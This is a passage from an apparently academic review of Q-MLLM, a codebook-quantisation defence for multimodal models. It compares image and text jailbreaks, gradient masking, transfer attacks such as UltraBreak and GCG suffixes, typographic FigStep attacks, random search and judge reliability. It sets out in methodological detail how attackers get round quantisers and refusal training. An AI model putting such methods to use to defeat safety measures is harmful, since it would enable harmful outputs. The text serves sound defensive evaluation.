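If an image becomes a sequence of tokens, attacking it should be about as hard as attacking text. Rando and colleagues compared the two on the same Chameleon model. A successful search took about 100 steps in either case, but the steps differ. For an image, the attacker runs the model forward once and backward once over 1,024 image tokens. For a suffix of 20 tokens, he runs it backward once to shortlist replacements, then forward 512 times to try them. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, they estimate the cost as follows:

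| Attack | Positions that the attacker controls | Relative cost of a success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, with the shortcut | 1,024 | 400,000 | 71.3% |
| Text suffix (GCG) | 20 | 1,060,000 | 63.8% |

They conclude that images are the better target because the image attack succeeded more often with about a third of the computation. This holds only with the shortcut in place. With the real tokenizer, the image attack succeeded on 47.5% of the requests, less often than the suffix attack. The computation estimate also excludes training the shortcut, though an attacker has to do that only once per model.

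This comparison suggests that even a quantiser that made images as safe as text would leave a determined white-box attacker with many options. Images are normally easier to exploit than text, but quantisation made them somewhat harder to exploit than text on Chameleon. Text is also discrete, however, and the suffix search still succeeded on nearly two thirds of the requests.

Tokens also offer a possible defence that continuous vectors do not. Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as words, so a developer can compute an image's perplexity and block improbable images. This filter would not have stopped these attacks, because the optimised images had a lower perplexity than ordinary photographs, although the suffixes raised the average perplexity of the prompt.

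### Circuit Breakers against images

Rando and colleagues then tried to protect Chameleon by training its language model with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the internal states leading to harmful output so that the model stops producing a coherent harmful answer. They used only text for this training, then optimised new images against the protected model. The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 0% for the one-hot version, from 70.0% to 3.8% for the embedding version, and from 63.8% to 10.0% for GCG.

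The attacker did better with a universal image, which he optimises on one set of requests and then uses on others. The best universal images succeeded on 72.5% of requests against the unprotected model, and a universal image succeeded on 10.0% (8 of 80) against Circuit Breakers. The usual figure of under 4% therefore applies only to images made for a single request. If the searches for those images had converged, the images should have done at least as well as the universal one, so the searches probably stopped short of the best images.

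The shortcut was in place during the tests with separate images, so the image vectors were in effect continuous. Circuit Breakers still stopped nearly all of these attacks. The protection came from the language model, as it did in SafeMLLM, where training on word-like vectors also carried over to images.

However, the protected model often answered in gibberish. About a third of its answers to the attacks with separate images were neither unsafe nor refusals. Rando and colleagues did not count answers with more than 15 special characters as jailbreaks, because the judge models sometimes misclassified them as harmful. They did not measure how much worse the model performed on ordinary tasks. They also did not adapt the attack's objective to the defence, for example by adding a term to steer the internal states that Circuit Breakers acts on, so these low rates are open to the same doubt as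 Q-MLLM's.

### Attacks that stop short of the quantiser

An attacker can also avoid the quantiser's gradient altogether. Bhagwatkar and colleagues change the image so that the encoder's vectors move as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\|h_i(X+\delta)-h_i(X)\|_2^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th vector before quantisation, and $T$ is the number of vectors. The gradient runs only through the encoder, which is smooth, so the attacker needs neither the codebook nor the language model. If the vectors move far enough, they land in other cells and the codes change.

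They counted these changes in two versions of TiTok, a tokenizer that describes a picture with 128 tokens. A budget of 4/255 was enough to change 125 to 127 of the 128 tokens on average. TiTok's codebook has 8,192 entries, so it describes a picture in about 1,700 bits, roughly a fifth of what Q-MLLM passes on. A coarser description evidently does not guarantee that small pixel changes disappear.

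The counts were nearly as high when the model still gave the right answer, so an attacker can easily change the codes but will find it harder to do so in a useful way. This fits the toy example in which the estimator pointed across the boundary to a worse code.

An attacker can also move the vectors towards a target instead of just away from their starting point. Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a photograph of fruit so that its vectors resembled those of a dog, and UniTok-MLLM, a chat model that combines the UniTok tokenizer with Llama 2, then described a dog. They show only three such examples, but the method suggests a way for a Q-MLLM attacker to find pixels that produce the codes he wants. If he knows those codes, he can pull the vectors towards them with an ordinary gradient through CLIP and the projector. Finding which codes would jailbreak the model is still a discrete search, like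 the search for a suffix.

The same researchers also attacked UniTok-MLLM as a whole, using its answers to questions about pictures. Without an attack, its average accuracy on three question sets was 66.9%. With a budget of 4/255, attacking the encoder alone reduced this to about 35%, and attacking the whole model reduced it to 6.4%. UniTok picks eight codes for each position in the image, each from a separate codebook of 4,096, so it preserves more detail than Q-MLLM. The TiTok results make it unlikely that the extra detail alone explains the drop in accuracy.

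### Adversarially trained tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also put their adversarially trained versions of UniTok's encoder into UniTok-MLLM. The table shows how well the model then answered the questions for each attack budget used in training.

| Tokenizer | Accuracy, clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Retrained at 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
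| Retrained at 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| Retrained at 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| Retrained at 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

Retraining at 8/255 raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 6.4% to 39.4% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by nearly eight points. Retraining at larger budgets lowered clean accuracy further and added almost no protection. The retrained model still lost a third of its accuracy under an attack whose budget is small for a jailbreak.

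Training only the encoder is also faster than training the complete model. On the smaller version of TiTok, a training step took 1.17 seconds per sample for the encoder alone and 2.56 seconds for the complete model. Training the complete model to classify ten kinds of object made it more robust on that task, but made the tokenizer much worse for others. When the researchers put the tokenizer back into a retrieval model, accuracy on one clean test fell from 71.8% to 15.2%, compared with a fall to 60.4% after encoder-only training.

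One of their results shows that a failed attack can look like robustness. When they repeated the attack on the encoder's vectors against the tokenizers retrained at 8/255, no tokens changed on average. Yet an attack on the whole model, with half that budget, lowered its accuracy considerably. Because the model receives only tokens, its answer cannot change unless at least one token does, so the first attack had failed even though the tokens could be changed.

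### What carries over to Q-MLLM

There are fair reasons not to apply the percentages for Chameleon's tokenizer, TiTok and UniTok to Q-MLLM. Those tokenizers were designed to reconstruct or generate images, not to defend against attacks, and Q-MLLM's quantisers sit in a different place, after CLIP and the projector. But Q-MLLM's training isn't designed to keep small pixel changes from moving the patch vectors either. Its defence comes from the quantisation itself, which the other models share.

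The defender can also reply that a wrong answer is not a jailbreak. Many changes to the codes will ruin a description, while only a few may make the model comply with a request that it would normally refuse. The fall from 66.9% to 6.4% is therefore evidence that an attacker can get past the quantiser, but not that he can then make the model do what he wants. In some other examples, Bhagwatkar and colleagues chose a harmful sentence in advance, such as an insult or a fraudulent request for money, and altered a harmless photograph until UniTok-MLLM produced that sentence as the caption. This takes precise control over the output, but the model had no harmful request to refuse, so these examples do not show that the attack defeats refusal training. The only jailbreak rate in these experiments is for Chameleon, where the attack overcame refusals in 47.5% of cases.

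Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence may be masking its gradient. Q-MLLM's published results show three of them, although each has another possible explanation:

| Warning sign | Result for Q-MLLM | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with no pixel limit does not always succeed | ImgJP never succeeded in 520 attempts | The model may refuse a typed request whatever the picture shows |
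| A looser limit does not help the attacker | ImgJP succeeded 0% of the time at all three limits | The same |
| Attacks without a gradient do better than attacks with one | FigStep succeeded 3.4% of the time, MM-SafetyBench 3.5%, ImgJP 0% | FigStep and MM-SafetyBench put the harmful content in the picture, so they exploit another weakness |

If an unlimited attack on an image classifier fails, the attack is almost certainly a poor one, because an attacker who may change every pixel can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. The same reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because there may be no picture that would make a given model comply. For example, a model that ignored its images would withstand every adversarial image. The signs are therefore a reason to test Q-MLLM again, but they don't prove that it is weak.

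How to interpret Q-MLLM's result depends largely on which gradient the attacks used, which Zhao and colleagues do not specify. The attack's loss fell early on, which suggests that the attacks used the same approximation as training. If so, Q-MLLM has already withstood a simple straight-through attack, and its result is better than a sceptic might assume.

That attack would still be far from fully adaptive. Zhao and colleagues reused ImgJP's original set-up, and they report different step sizes for only one request. Rando and colleagues' success rate ranged from 0% to 47.5% depending on a single setting, so a result from one configuration is weak evidence. The loss may also stay flat while the attack moves towards a boundary, as in the toy example. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that their attacks usually worked better when they measured progress by the vectors before quantisation instead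 of the codes after it.

Zhao and colleagues have published their code, which should make part of this easy to resolve. It should show whether the quantiser passes a gradient back during the attack, and whether the attack runs the real quantiser when it computes the loss.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A convincing test would need a control, several adaptive attacks and a way to tell a failed search from a robust model. It could run as follows:

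1. Train a copy of Q-MLLM without quantisers, with the same language model and the same data. By Zhao and colleagues' own figures for LLaVA-1.5, this takes about 30 hours on one H100 processor.
2. Send both models the 520 harmful requests used for ImgJP, first as text alone and then with an ordinary photograph, to find out what they answer without an attack.
3. Attack Q-MLLM with the real quantiser in the forward pass and several substitutes in the backward pass, including the straight-through estimator, Chen and colleagues' weighted average and a trained shortcut like Rando and colleagues'. Tune each one on separate requests, start it from several images, and continue until further steps no longer help.
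4. Use the same attacks to make Q-MLLM describe a harmless picture wrongly. If they cannot do even this, the attacks are probably at fault.
5. Let the attacker choose the 576 patch codes directly, without having to find an image that produces them.
6. Record how many codes each attack changes and how close the patch vectors were to a boundary at the start.

The testers should follow Athalye and colleagues' advice and count a request as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks obtains a harmful answer. If they averaged over the attacks instead, each weak attack would make the defence look stronger. Testing more requests would add little, because zero successes in 520 attempts already puts the true success rate for that particular attack below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of attack.

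Choosing the codes directly is the most informative step because it separates two reasons Q-MLLM might be safe. If a thorough search finds no set of codes that makes the model comply, the restriction to listed codes protects it however good the attacker's gradient is. That would be a stronger result than Zhao and colleagues claim. If such codes exist but none of the attacks finds an image that produces them, Q-MLLM is safe only until someone finds a better search. If the attacks on the pixels succeed about as often as they do on the copy without quantisers, the perfect score against ImgJP was due to gradient masking.

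## What quantisation does against attacks that need no gradient

A missing gradient stops only attackers who want to compute one through the target model. It makes no difference to someone who draws a request in a picture, types a role-play, reuses an image optimised on another model or tries random changes. Only 16 of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate assume full access to the model throughout, the situation Q-MLLM's patch codebook is meant for. These counts cover peer-reviewed papers, so they are weak evidence of which attacks people actually use.

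Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that Q-MLLM resists written and illustrated requests almost as well as it resists optimised pixels. If quantisation is the reason, it must do something besides remove the gradient.

### Requests written or illustrated in the picture

FigStep, which puts the request in an image as text, still works on models newer than those it was first tested on. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on six open models with 315 questions, leaving out legal, financial and health advice because it is debatable whether those answers are harmful. Qwen2.5-VL complied with 14% of the questions without an attack and 54% with FigStep. For GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers, the rates were 46% and 88%. Only LLaVA-1.6 complied less often under FigStep, and it complied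 with 80% of the questions without an attack.

By comparison, FigStep succeeded against Q-MLLM-7B only 3.4% of the time, and MM-SafetyBench's illustrated requests succeeded 3.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the codes reproduce the harmful content less exactly, so it is less likely to trigger an unsafe answer.

But the patch codebook cannot distinguish harmful writing from harmless writing, because its training used ordinary captioned pictures and did not mark any patch code as dangerous. If the codes blur a drawn request for a weapon, they should also blur a bus timetable. If this explanation is right, Q-MLLM should read text in pictures badly in general, which can be checked against the reading score in MM-Vet, the test of general ability. In the table, "retrained" means Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the data used for LLaVA-Next to recover lost performance.

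| Model | Reading score | Recognition score | FigStep (ASR) | MM-SafetyBench (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 57.0% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 23.4 | 39.2 | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 19.4 | 27.2 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Q-MLLM-8B | 20.1 | 28.4 | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| Q-MLLM-7B, retrained | 21.9 | 35.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Q-MLLM-8B, retrained | 22.9 | 36.0 | Not reported | Not reported |

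Q-MLLM-7B's MM-Vet score for reading is 8% lower than LLaVA-1.5's, while FigStep's success rate is 94% lower. Its recognition score is 18% lower, while the success rate of illustrated requests is 90% lower. The losses in reading and recognition seem too small to explain the defence rates, but MM-Vet is a crude measure for this purpose. LLaVA-1.5 scores only 21 out of 100 for reading, yet it reads FigStep's large, clean lettering well enough to be jailbroken more than half the time. A model could therefore lose the ability to follow an instruction shown in an image without losing many points on MM-Vet.

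Some text in images is still readable after it passes through the codebook. FigStep's typed prompt contains nothing harmful, so Q-MLLM can give a harmful answer only if it has read the text in the image. It did so 17 times, assuming Zhao and colleagues used all 500 of FigStep's questions.

The missing figures for the retrained versions matter because the retrained Q-MLLM-7B reads slightly better than LLaVA-1.5. If it still resisted FigStep, poor reading could hardly be the cause. The improvement in reading also casts some doubt on the fidelity argument. Zhao and colleagues normally keep the codebooks frozen and fine-tune only the language model. If they did so here, the codes already contained legible detail that the language model had not learned to use. A language model that reads the codes better might then also read harmful requests better.

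### Rival explanations

Q-MLLM's language model may simply refuse more often. It is unclear whether that model is Llama 2 or Vicuna, though this may only be loose naming, since the version of Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2. However, Q-MLLM-7B scored 66.2% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, compared with 61.2% for LLaVA-1.5, and it did slightly better on MM-Vet's scores for knowledge and for writing answers. Passing an image through a codebook cannot add scientific knowledge, so the language model or its training probably differed.

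Q-MLLM-7B refused all the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench requests when they came as text alone, so its language model will refuse them when it understands them. This text-only test doesn't show whether the model could read the requests when they came as pictures, because a model that reads a request and refuses it gets the same score as one that can't read it and describes the lettering. Zhao and colleagues don't report the same test for LLaVA-1.5. Gong and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied with 57% of their full set of 500 questions when these were typed plainly, but they allowed five attempts at each, so the two results are not directly comparable.

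A stricter language model is a less convincing explanation for the quantised InstructBLIP's results. Adding quantisers more than doubled its defence rate against FigStep, to 90.2%, while its ScienceQA score stayed the same and its scores on POPE, a test of whether the model can tell if certain objects are in a photograph, fell by only about one point. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they retrained its language model. If they did so with LLaVA-1.5's conversation data, that alone should not have made it refuse, because LLaVA-1.5 was trained on the same data and resists FigStep only 43% of the time.

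The check for harmful pictures could also be responsible. Zhao and colleagues describe Q-MLLM as running this check on every picture before the language model runs. Some of MM-SafetyBench's images presumably show weapons or pornography, which the check usually catches. The check would help less with categories such as fraud, which have no typical object.

To catch FigStep, the check would have to respond to text in the image. CLIP's summary vector responds to written words as well as objects, so a picture of the word "gun" might receive a code associated with guns. If Q-MLLM assigned pictures of text in general to a code with a harmful label, it would also refuse ordinary screenshots and scanned letters. This problem would not show up in the 3.6% false positive rate on neutral pictures unless those pictures included many pages of text.

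Another explanation is more favourable to quantisation. The language model may read the drawn request correctly and recognise it as harmful more easily when it arrives, like text, as codes from a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues suggest something like this when they claim to narrow the gap between text and image safety. The only related evidence is Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which replacing image vectors with word vectors reduced unsafe answers by 7%.

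### An ablation that would decide

The copy of Q-MLLM without quantisers that a fair test of adaptive attacks requires would be useful here too, provided it has the same language model and training data. Two further tests would separate the remaining explanations. One is to switch off Q-MLLM's check for harmful pictures and repeat both attacks. The other is to draw harmless requests in FigStep's format, such as an unfinished list of steps for repotting a plant, and count how often Q-MLLM completes them sensibly. The explanations predict different combinations of results:

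| Explanation | Copy without quantisers or picture check | Q-MLLM with the picture check off | Harmless requests in FigStep's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| The codes blur the writing | Complies often | Still resists | Q-MLLM misreads them |
| The language model refuses more | Still resists | Still resists | Q-MLLM completes them |
| The picture check blocks the attack | Complies often | Complies often | Q-MLLM refuses them if the check reacts to lettering |
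| Codes make refusals carry over from text | Complies often | Still resists | Q-MLLM completes them |

Testers should also sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and confused answers. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge only whether an answer contains harmful content, so a confused answer counts as a successful defence.

Several of these causes could easily operate at once, and the published figures cannot show how much each contributes, so any division of the results among them would be a guess.

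### The text channel

Quantising the image does not change the text a user types, which never passes through a codebook. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that existing jailbreaks for language models may still work on multimodal ones. They list hand-written prompts, suffixes, genetic algorithms, and methods in which a second language model revises a request over several turns until the target complies. They tested Q-MLLM's text refusals only with plain requests, so its 100% scores don't measure how well it refuses disguised ones.

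Text attacks can also transfer between multimodal models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used GCG to optimise one suffix against two adapter models at a time and then tested it on 14 others, without any image. The success rate on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. Suffixes seemed to work better on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference. A quantiser would not change this, because it is part of the image pathway, which the attack never uses.

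A developer who wants protection against typed attacks therefore has to train the language model or add a text filter. After such training, the quantiser may add less protection, since SafeMLLM and CAT, which train the language model to refuse under attack, also stopped most optimised images on LLaVA. In Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, Q-MLLM beat CAT by 17 points on ImgJP with no pixel limit. The quantiser would add at most those 17 points, and only if Q-MLLM's perfect score holds against stronger attacks.

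### Images optimised on another model

An attacker without the target's weights can optimise an image on an open model and send it to the target. The search uses the open model's gradient, so a quantiser in the target does not block it. The image must then work on the target, even though it was optimised on a different model.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and took no more steps than attacking one, but it failed on every model outside the group.

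Transfer improved only between very similar models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models that started from identical weights and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were. An image optimised on one model scored about 87.5% on that model and raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An attack optimised on eight close relatives of the target worked almost as well as one optimised on the target itself. It failed only on a relative whose projector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

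Given these findings, an ordinary adapter model with its own projector would probably resist most adversarial images made for other models. If someone tested Q-MLLM and found that it resists them too, that would be weak evidence that quantisation helps.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transfer attacks are impossible. They suspect that attack images transfer poorly because the search for them has too much freedom. There are roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures, so it is easy to find one that exploits peculiarities of the attacked models, however many models are attacked. They suggest that restricting the search might produce images that transfer better.

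### Why text transfers better than images

Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation, based on where an attack enters the model. Take a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and multiplies it by weights $w$. A second network can compute exactly the same function with differently arranged internal vectors:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

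The matrix $Q$ cancels out, so any change to $x$ affects both networks equally. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal vector, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. Suppose that $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the most damaging change for the first network. The average size of the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then about

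$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. The formula only illustrates the principle because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, real networks differ by more than a rotation.

On this account, models share words as inputs, but the image vectors in an adapter model behave like internal vectors because each developer trains a separate projector. Gupta and colleagues found no pair of models with similar image vectors after the projector. The attack did transfer when they optimised those vectors directly against the language model, without the encoder and projector.

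If two models share a published tokenizer, an image reaches both as the same sequence of tokens, much as a sentence does, so the account implies that attacks might transfer between them more easily than between adapter models. The available evidence suggests otherwise, since Rando and colleagues' images all failed on the larger Chameleon, which uses the same image tokenizer as the smaller one. Gupta and colleagues did not test such models and can only suggest that the two Chameleons represent images differently internally. Q-MLLM would not share codes with a separately trained model anyway, because it learns its codebook together with its own projector.

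### Transfer to closed models

Claims that adversarial images transfer to commercial models can refer to two different kinds of attack. The first makes the model misidentify what an image shows, for example by describing a photograph of fruit as a dog, and the second makes it answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Cui and colleagues place several works in the first group, including *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in its subtitle.

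A wrong description is easier to transfer between models than a jailbreak, because the model isn't trained to refuse it and different encoders have learned to recognise much the same objects. It could still help an attacker get a forbidden picture past an image filter. Q-MLLM's check for harmful pictures is a possible target, since it starts from CLIP's public encoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed captions by attacking only a tokenizer's features, which works on any model that uses that tokenizer.

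Cui and colleagues designed UltraBreak to get past a model's refusals. It restricts the search much as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. During the search, it shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random, so only patterns that survive these changes are useful, and it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also accepts any output close in meaning to the desired answer rather than requiring exact words. The finished image contains smooth shapes that resemble letters.

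They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL and tried it on other models. UltraBreak also adds a typed instruction about how to begin the answer, which is a small text attack in its own right. The table separates its effect from that of the image, using the same 315 questions as before:

| Target model | No attack | Typed instruction alone | Instruction and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
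| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |

The image clearly strengthened the attack on three of the four models, most of all on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V-Thinking. On LLaVA-1.6 the text alone was enough. So an image can defeat refusals on models it was not optimised on, at least among open models of moderate size. This is consistent with the earlier failures, because an image made by Qi and colleagues' method, without these restrictions, was no better on average than no attack.

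There is much less evidence for closed models. Cui and colleagues tested only small ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and left out the most harmful requests. The average success rate was 32.3%, compared with 20.0% without an attack. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the attack added roughly 18 successes in 150 attempts. Some of these may be due to the typed instruction, since Cui and colleagues report no figure for it alone on these models. UltraBreak also worked less well on larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so it may not defeat the largest commercial systems.

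UltraBreak would be a good test for Q-MLLM. Zhao and colleagues argue that quantisation removes finely tuned pixel patterns, but UltraBreak's patterns are coarse by design and have to work after rotation and rescaling. They may well also work after quantisation with a codebook that preserves enough detail for reading. The test requires only one image and no gradient through Q-MLLM. Yige Li is an author of both papers.

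### Random search

An attacker can also optimise an image using only the target's outputs, by trying random changes and keeping those that help. Zhao and colleagues did not test Q-MLLM against any such method.

Quantisation slows such a search but does not block it. In the toy codebook, a vector at (0.30, 0.10) changes code when it moves more than 0.20 to the right. If the attacker tries random horizontal pushes between −0.30 and 0.30, one in six will cross the boundary. He learns nothing from the other five, whereas with an unquantised model he would see a slight improvement or decline each time. Larger changes cross boundaries more often, and a jailbreak attacker usually has no limit on how much he can change the pixels.

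Zhao and colleagues expect random search to work poorly partly because the objective is complex and the model is large. Both reasons apply equally to text, yet their appendix lists random search among the methods researchers use to jailbreak language models with text. A better reason to doubt that random search would work on images is the number of pixel values to adjust, since each run of the model gives the attacker only one score.

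The search also needs a score that improves gradually. An attacker with the weights can compute the probability of a compliant answer after every change. Even at 1.18 seconds per run, Q-MLLM's average time for a whole answer, 10,000 runs would take about three and a quarter hours. An attacker using a closed service may see only the same refusal after every change, so he cannot tell which changes help. If the service reports the probabilities of its output tokens, he can use them as a score, but the provider could notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account.

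Random search is worth running on Q-MLLM, even if few attackers would choose it, because it could help explain why ImgJP's loss stopped falling. The cause could be a poor gradient or a robust model. If a random search starting from the stalled image lowered the loss further, that would show that the gradient was the cause.

In the simplest search, an attacker varies the written request rather than individual pixels, changing the wording, typeface or layout of a FigStep picture and sending it again. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success against Q-MLLM-7B, half of all requests would succeed within 20 attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a close variant. A test with one picture per request doesn't measure how much lower.

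## How far reported defence rates can be trusted

Zhao and colleagues report that Q-MLLM has a defence success rate of 98.4% against jailbreaks and 75.9% on harmful pictures, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. Stronger attacks might change these figures, which also depend on how many requests the testers send, how they average the results and the criteria their judge uses to identify harm. The rates for other defences depend on the same choices.

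### Forty requests

Q-MLLM-7B's DSR of 97.5% against Qi and colleagues' attack means that it withstood 39 of 40 requests. If those 40 are a random sample of the requests an attacker might send, the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ requests, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

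with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence.

| Defence | Requests withstood | DSR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-MLLM-7B | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87.1% to 99.6% |
| CAT | 38 of 40 | 95.0% | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| ETA | 36 of 40 | 90.0% | 76.9% to 96.0% |
| MLLM-Protector | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 73.9% to 94.5% |
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 20 of 40 | 50.0% | 35.2% to 64.8% |

All four defences clearly helped, but the test is too small to rank them, even when two defences are compared request by request. If Q-MLLM's one failure was also among ETA's four, the two would differ on three requests, all in Q-MLLM's favour. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference.

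The comparison on FigStep is firmer because it uses 500 questions. Q-MLLM-7B's defence rate is 96.6% (confidence interval 94.6% to 97.9%) and ETA's is 92.2% (89.5% to 94.2%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. Qi and colleagues' attack, in its original form, optimises one image and uses it with every request. If that image happens to be weak, the attack is less likely to succeed on each of the 40 requests, so a tester would need to optimise several images to find out how often the attack works.

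### One average from six columns

The 98.4% is the mean of six scores. Four are for attacks that need gradients, three of them ImgJP with different limits on the pixel changes and the other Qi and colleagues' attack. However, more than half of the works that Jain and colleagues tabulate assume no access to the weights. The table shows how the published averages change under other weightings. The second column counts ImgJP once, as the mean of its three results. The third uses only FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which need no gradients, and the last gives each defence's lowest score of the six.

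| Defence | As published | Each attack once | Attacks without gradients | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-MLLM-7B | 98.4% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| Q-MLLM-8B | 96.9% | 95.1% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| InstructBLIP with quantisers | 95.9% | 93.9% | 89.0% | 87.8% |
| ETA | 92.1% | 90.4% | 88.2% | 84.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | 91.7% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| CAT | 84.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 58.2% |
| ECSO | 79.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 62.6% |
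| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 49.5% | 51.0% | 53.9% | 26.2% |

Q-MLLM-7B leads whether or not the average includes ImgJP, a gradient-based attack. The other two quantised models' leads depend more on ImgJP. InstructBLIP with quantisers is almost four points ahead of ETA in the published average, but less than one point ahead on the attacks that don't use gradients.

A defence's lowest score across attacks is arguably the most useful figure, because an attacker can choose the attack. CAT beats ECSO by five points on average, but its lowest score is worse. Even the lowest score overstates how well a defence works, since an attacker can also try several attacks on the same request. A test that accounted for this would run every attack on the same set of requests and count the requests for which the defence withstood all of them.

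### What the judge counts as harmful

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers with a fixed template that lists 16 categories, from pornography and hate speech to guns, knives, alcohol and cigarettes. GPT-4o receives only the answer, without the picture or the request, and must mark it as harmful if it refers to any of these categories.

This rule counts "a woman is slicing bread with a knife" as a harmful answer. If the model mistakes the knife for a spoon, its answer counts as safe. The DSRs of around 1% for undefended models on harmful pictures may therefore mostly show that the models correctly recognised what was in the pictures.

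The template can misjudge responses to jailbreaks in either direction. Taken literally, it would count a refusal as a failed defence if the refusal named the crime involved. It could also credit a model with a successful defence for answering FigStep's requests for legal, financial and medical advice, because it has no category for them. This second error should raise every model's defence rate, without necessarily favouring Q-MLLM.

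*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of judge matters by running six attacks on six open models and having the answers judged by both GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. FigStep's average success rate was 51.7% according to GPT-4 and 25.1% according to the classifier, while ImgJP's rates were closer, at 46.1% and 42.1%. FigStep therefore ranked above every attack with optimised pixels under GPT-4 and below all of them under the classifier. A defence paper that used GPT-4 to judge its baseline and the classifier to judge its own method could report that it had halved FigStep's success rate even if the defence had no effect.

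Many earlier studies used no model as a judge and simply searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, compared this keyword method with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

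A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Most of the values were negative or close to 0, but this may be less serious than it sounds, because kappa is hard to interpret when successes are rare. Suppose two methods each mark 5 of 100 answers as harmful, with no answers in common. Both give a success rate of 5%, and they agree on 90 answers. Chance alone would give agreement on 90.5, so kappa is −0.05.

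Guo and colleagues also devised a sham defence that told models to answer each question and then say "I'm sorry". It scored well with InternVL2, which follows instructions closely, although it was not designed to stop harmful answers. AdaShield's keyword counts have the same weakness, because a harmful answer that includes an apology can count as a refusal.

A stricter standard produces much lower success rates. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer for harm, fit to the request and detail. An attack succeeds only if the answer scores at least 3 out of 10 for harm and at least 3 out of 5 on each of the other two. By this standard, ImgJP succeeded against the larger MiniGPT-4 in 15.4% of attempts. Weng and colleagues, using different requests, had found rates of 65.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and 60.0% with the classifier.

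FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 without any defence varies even more between studies:

| Study | Requests | What counts as a success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard's developers, as quoted by Guo and colleagues | FigStep's own | No refusal phrase | 90.4% |
| Weng and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | GPT-4 marks the answer as harmful | 84.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | FigStep's own | GPT-4o finds a listed category | 57.0% |
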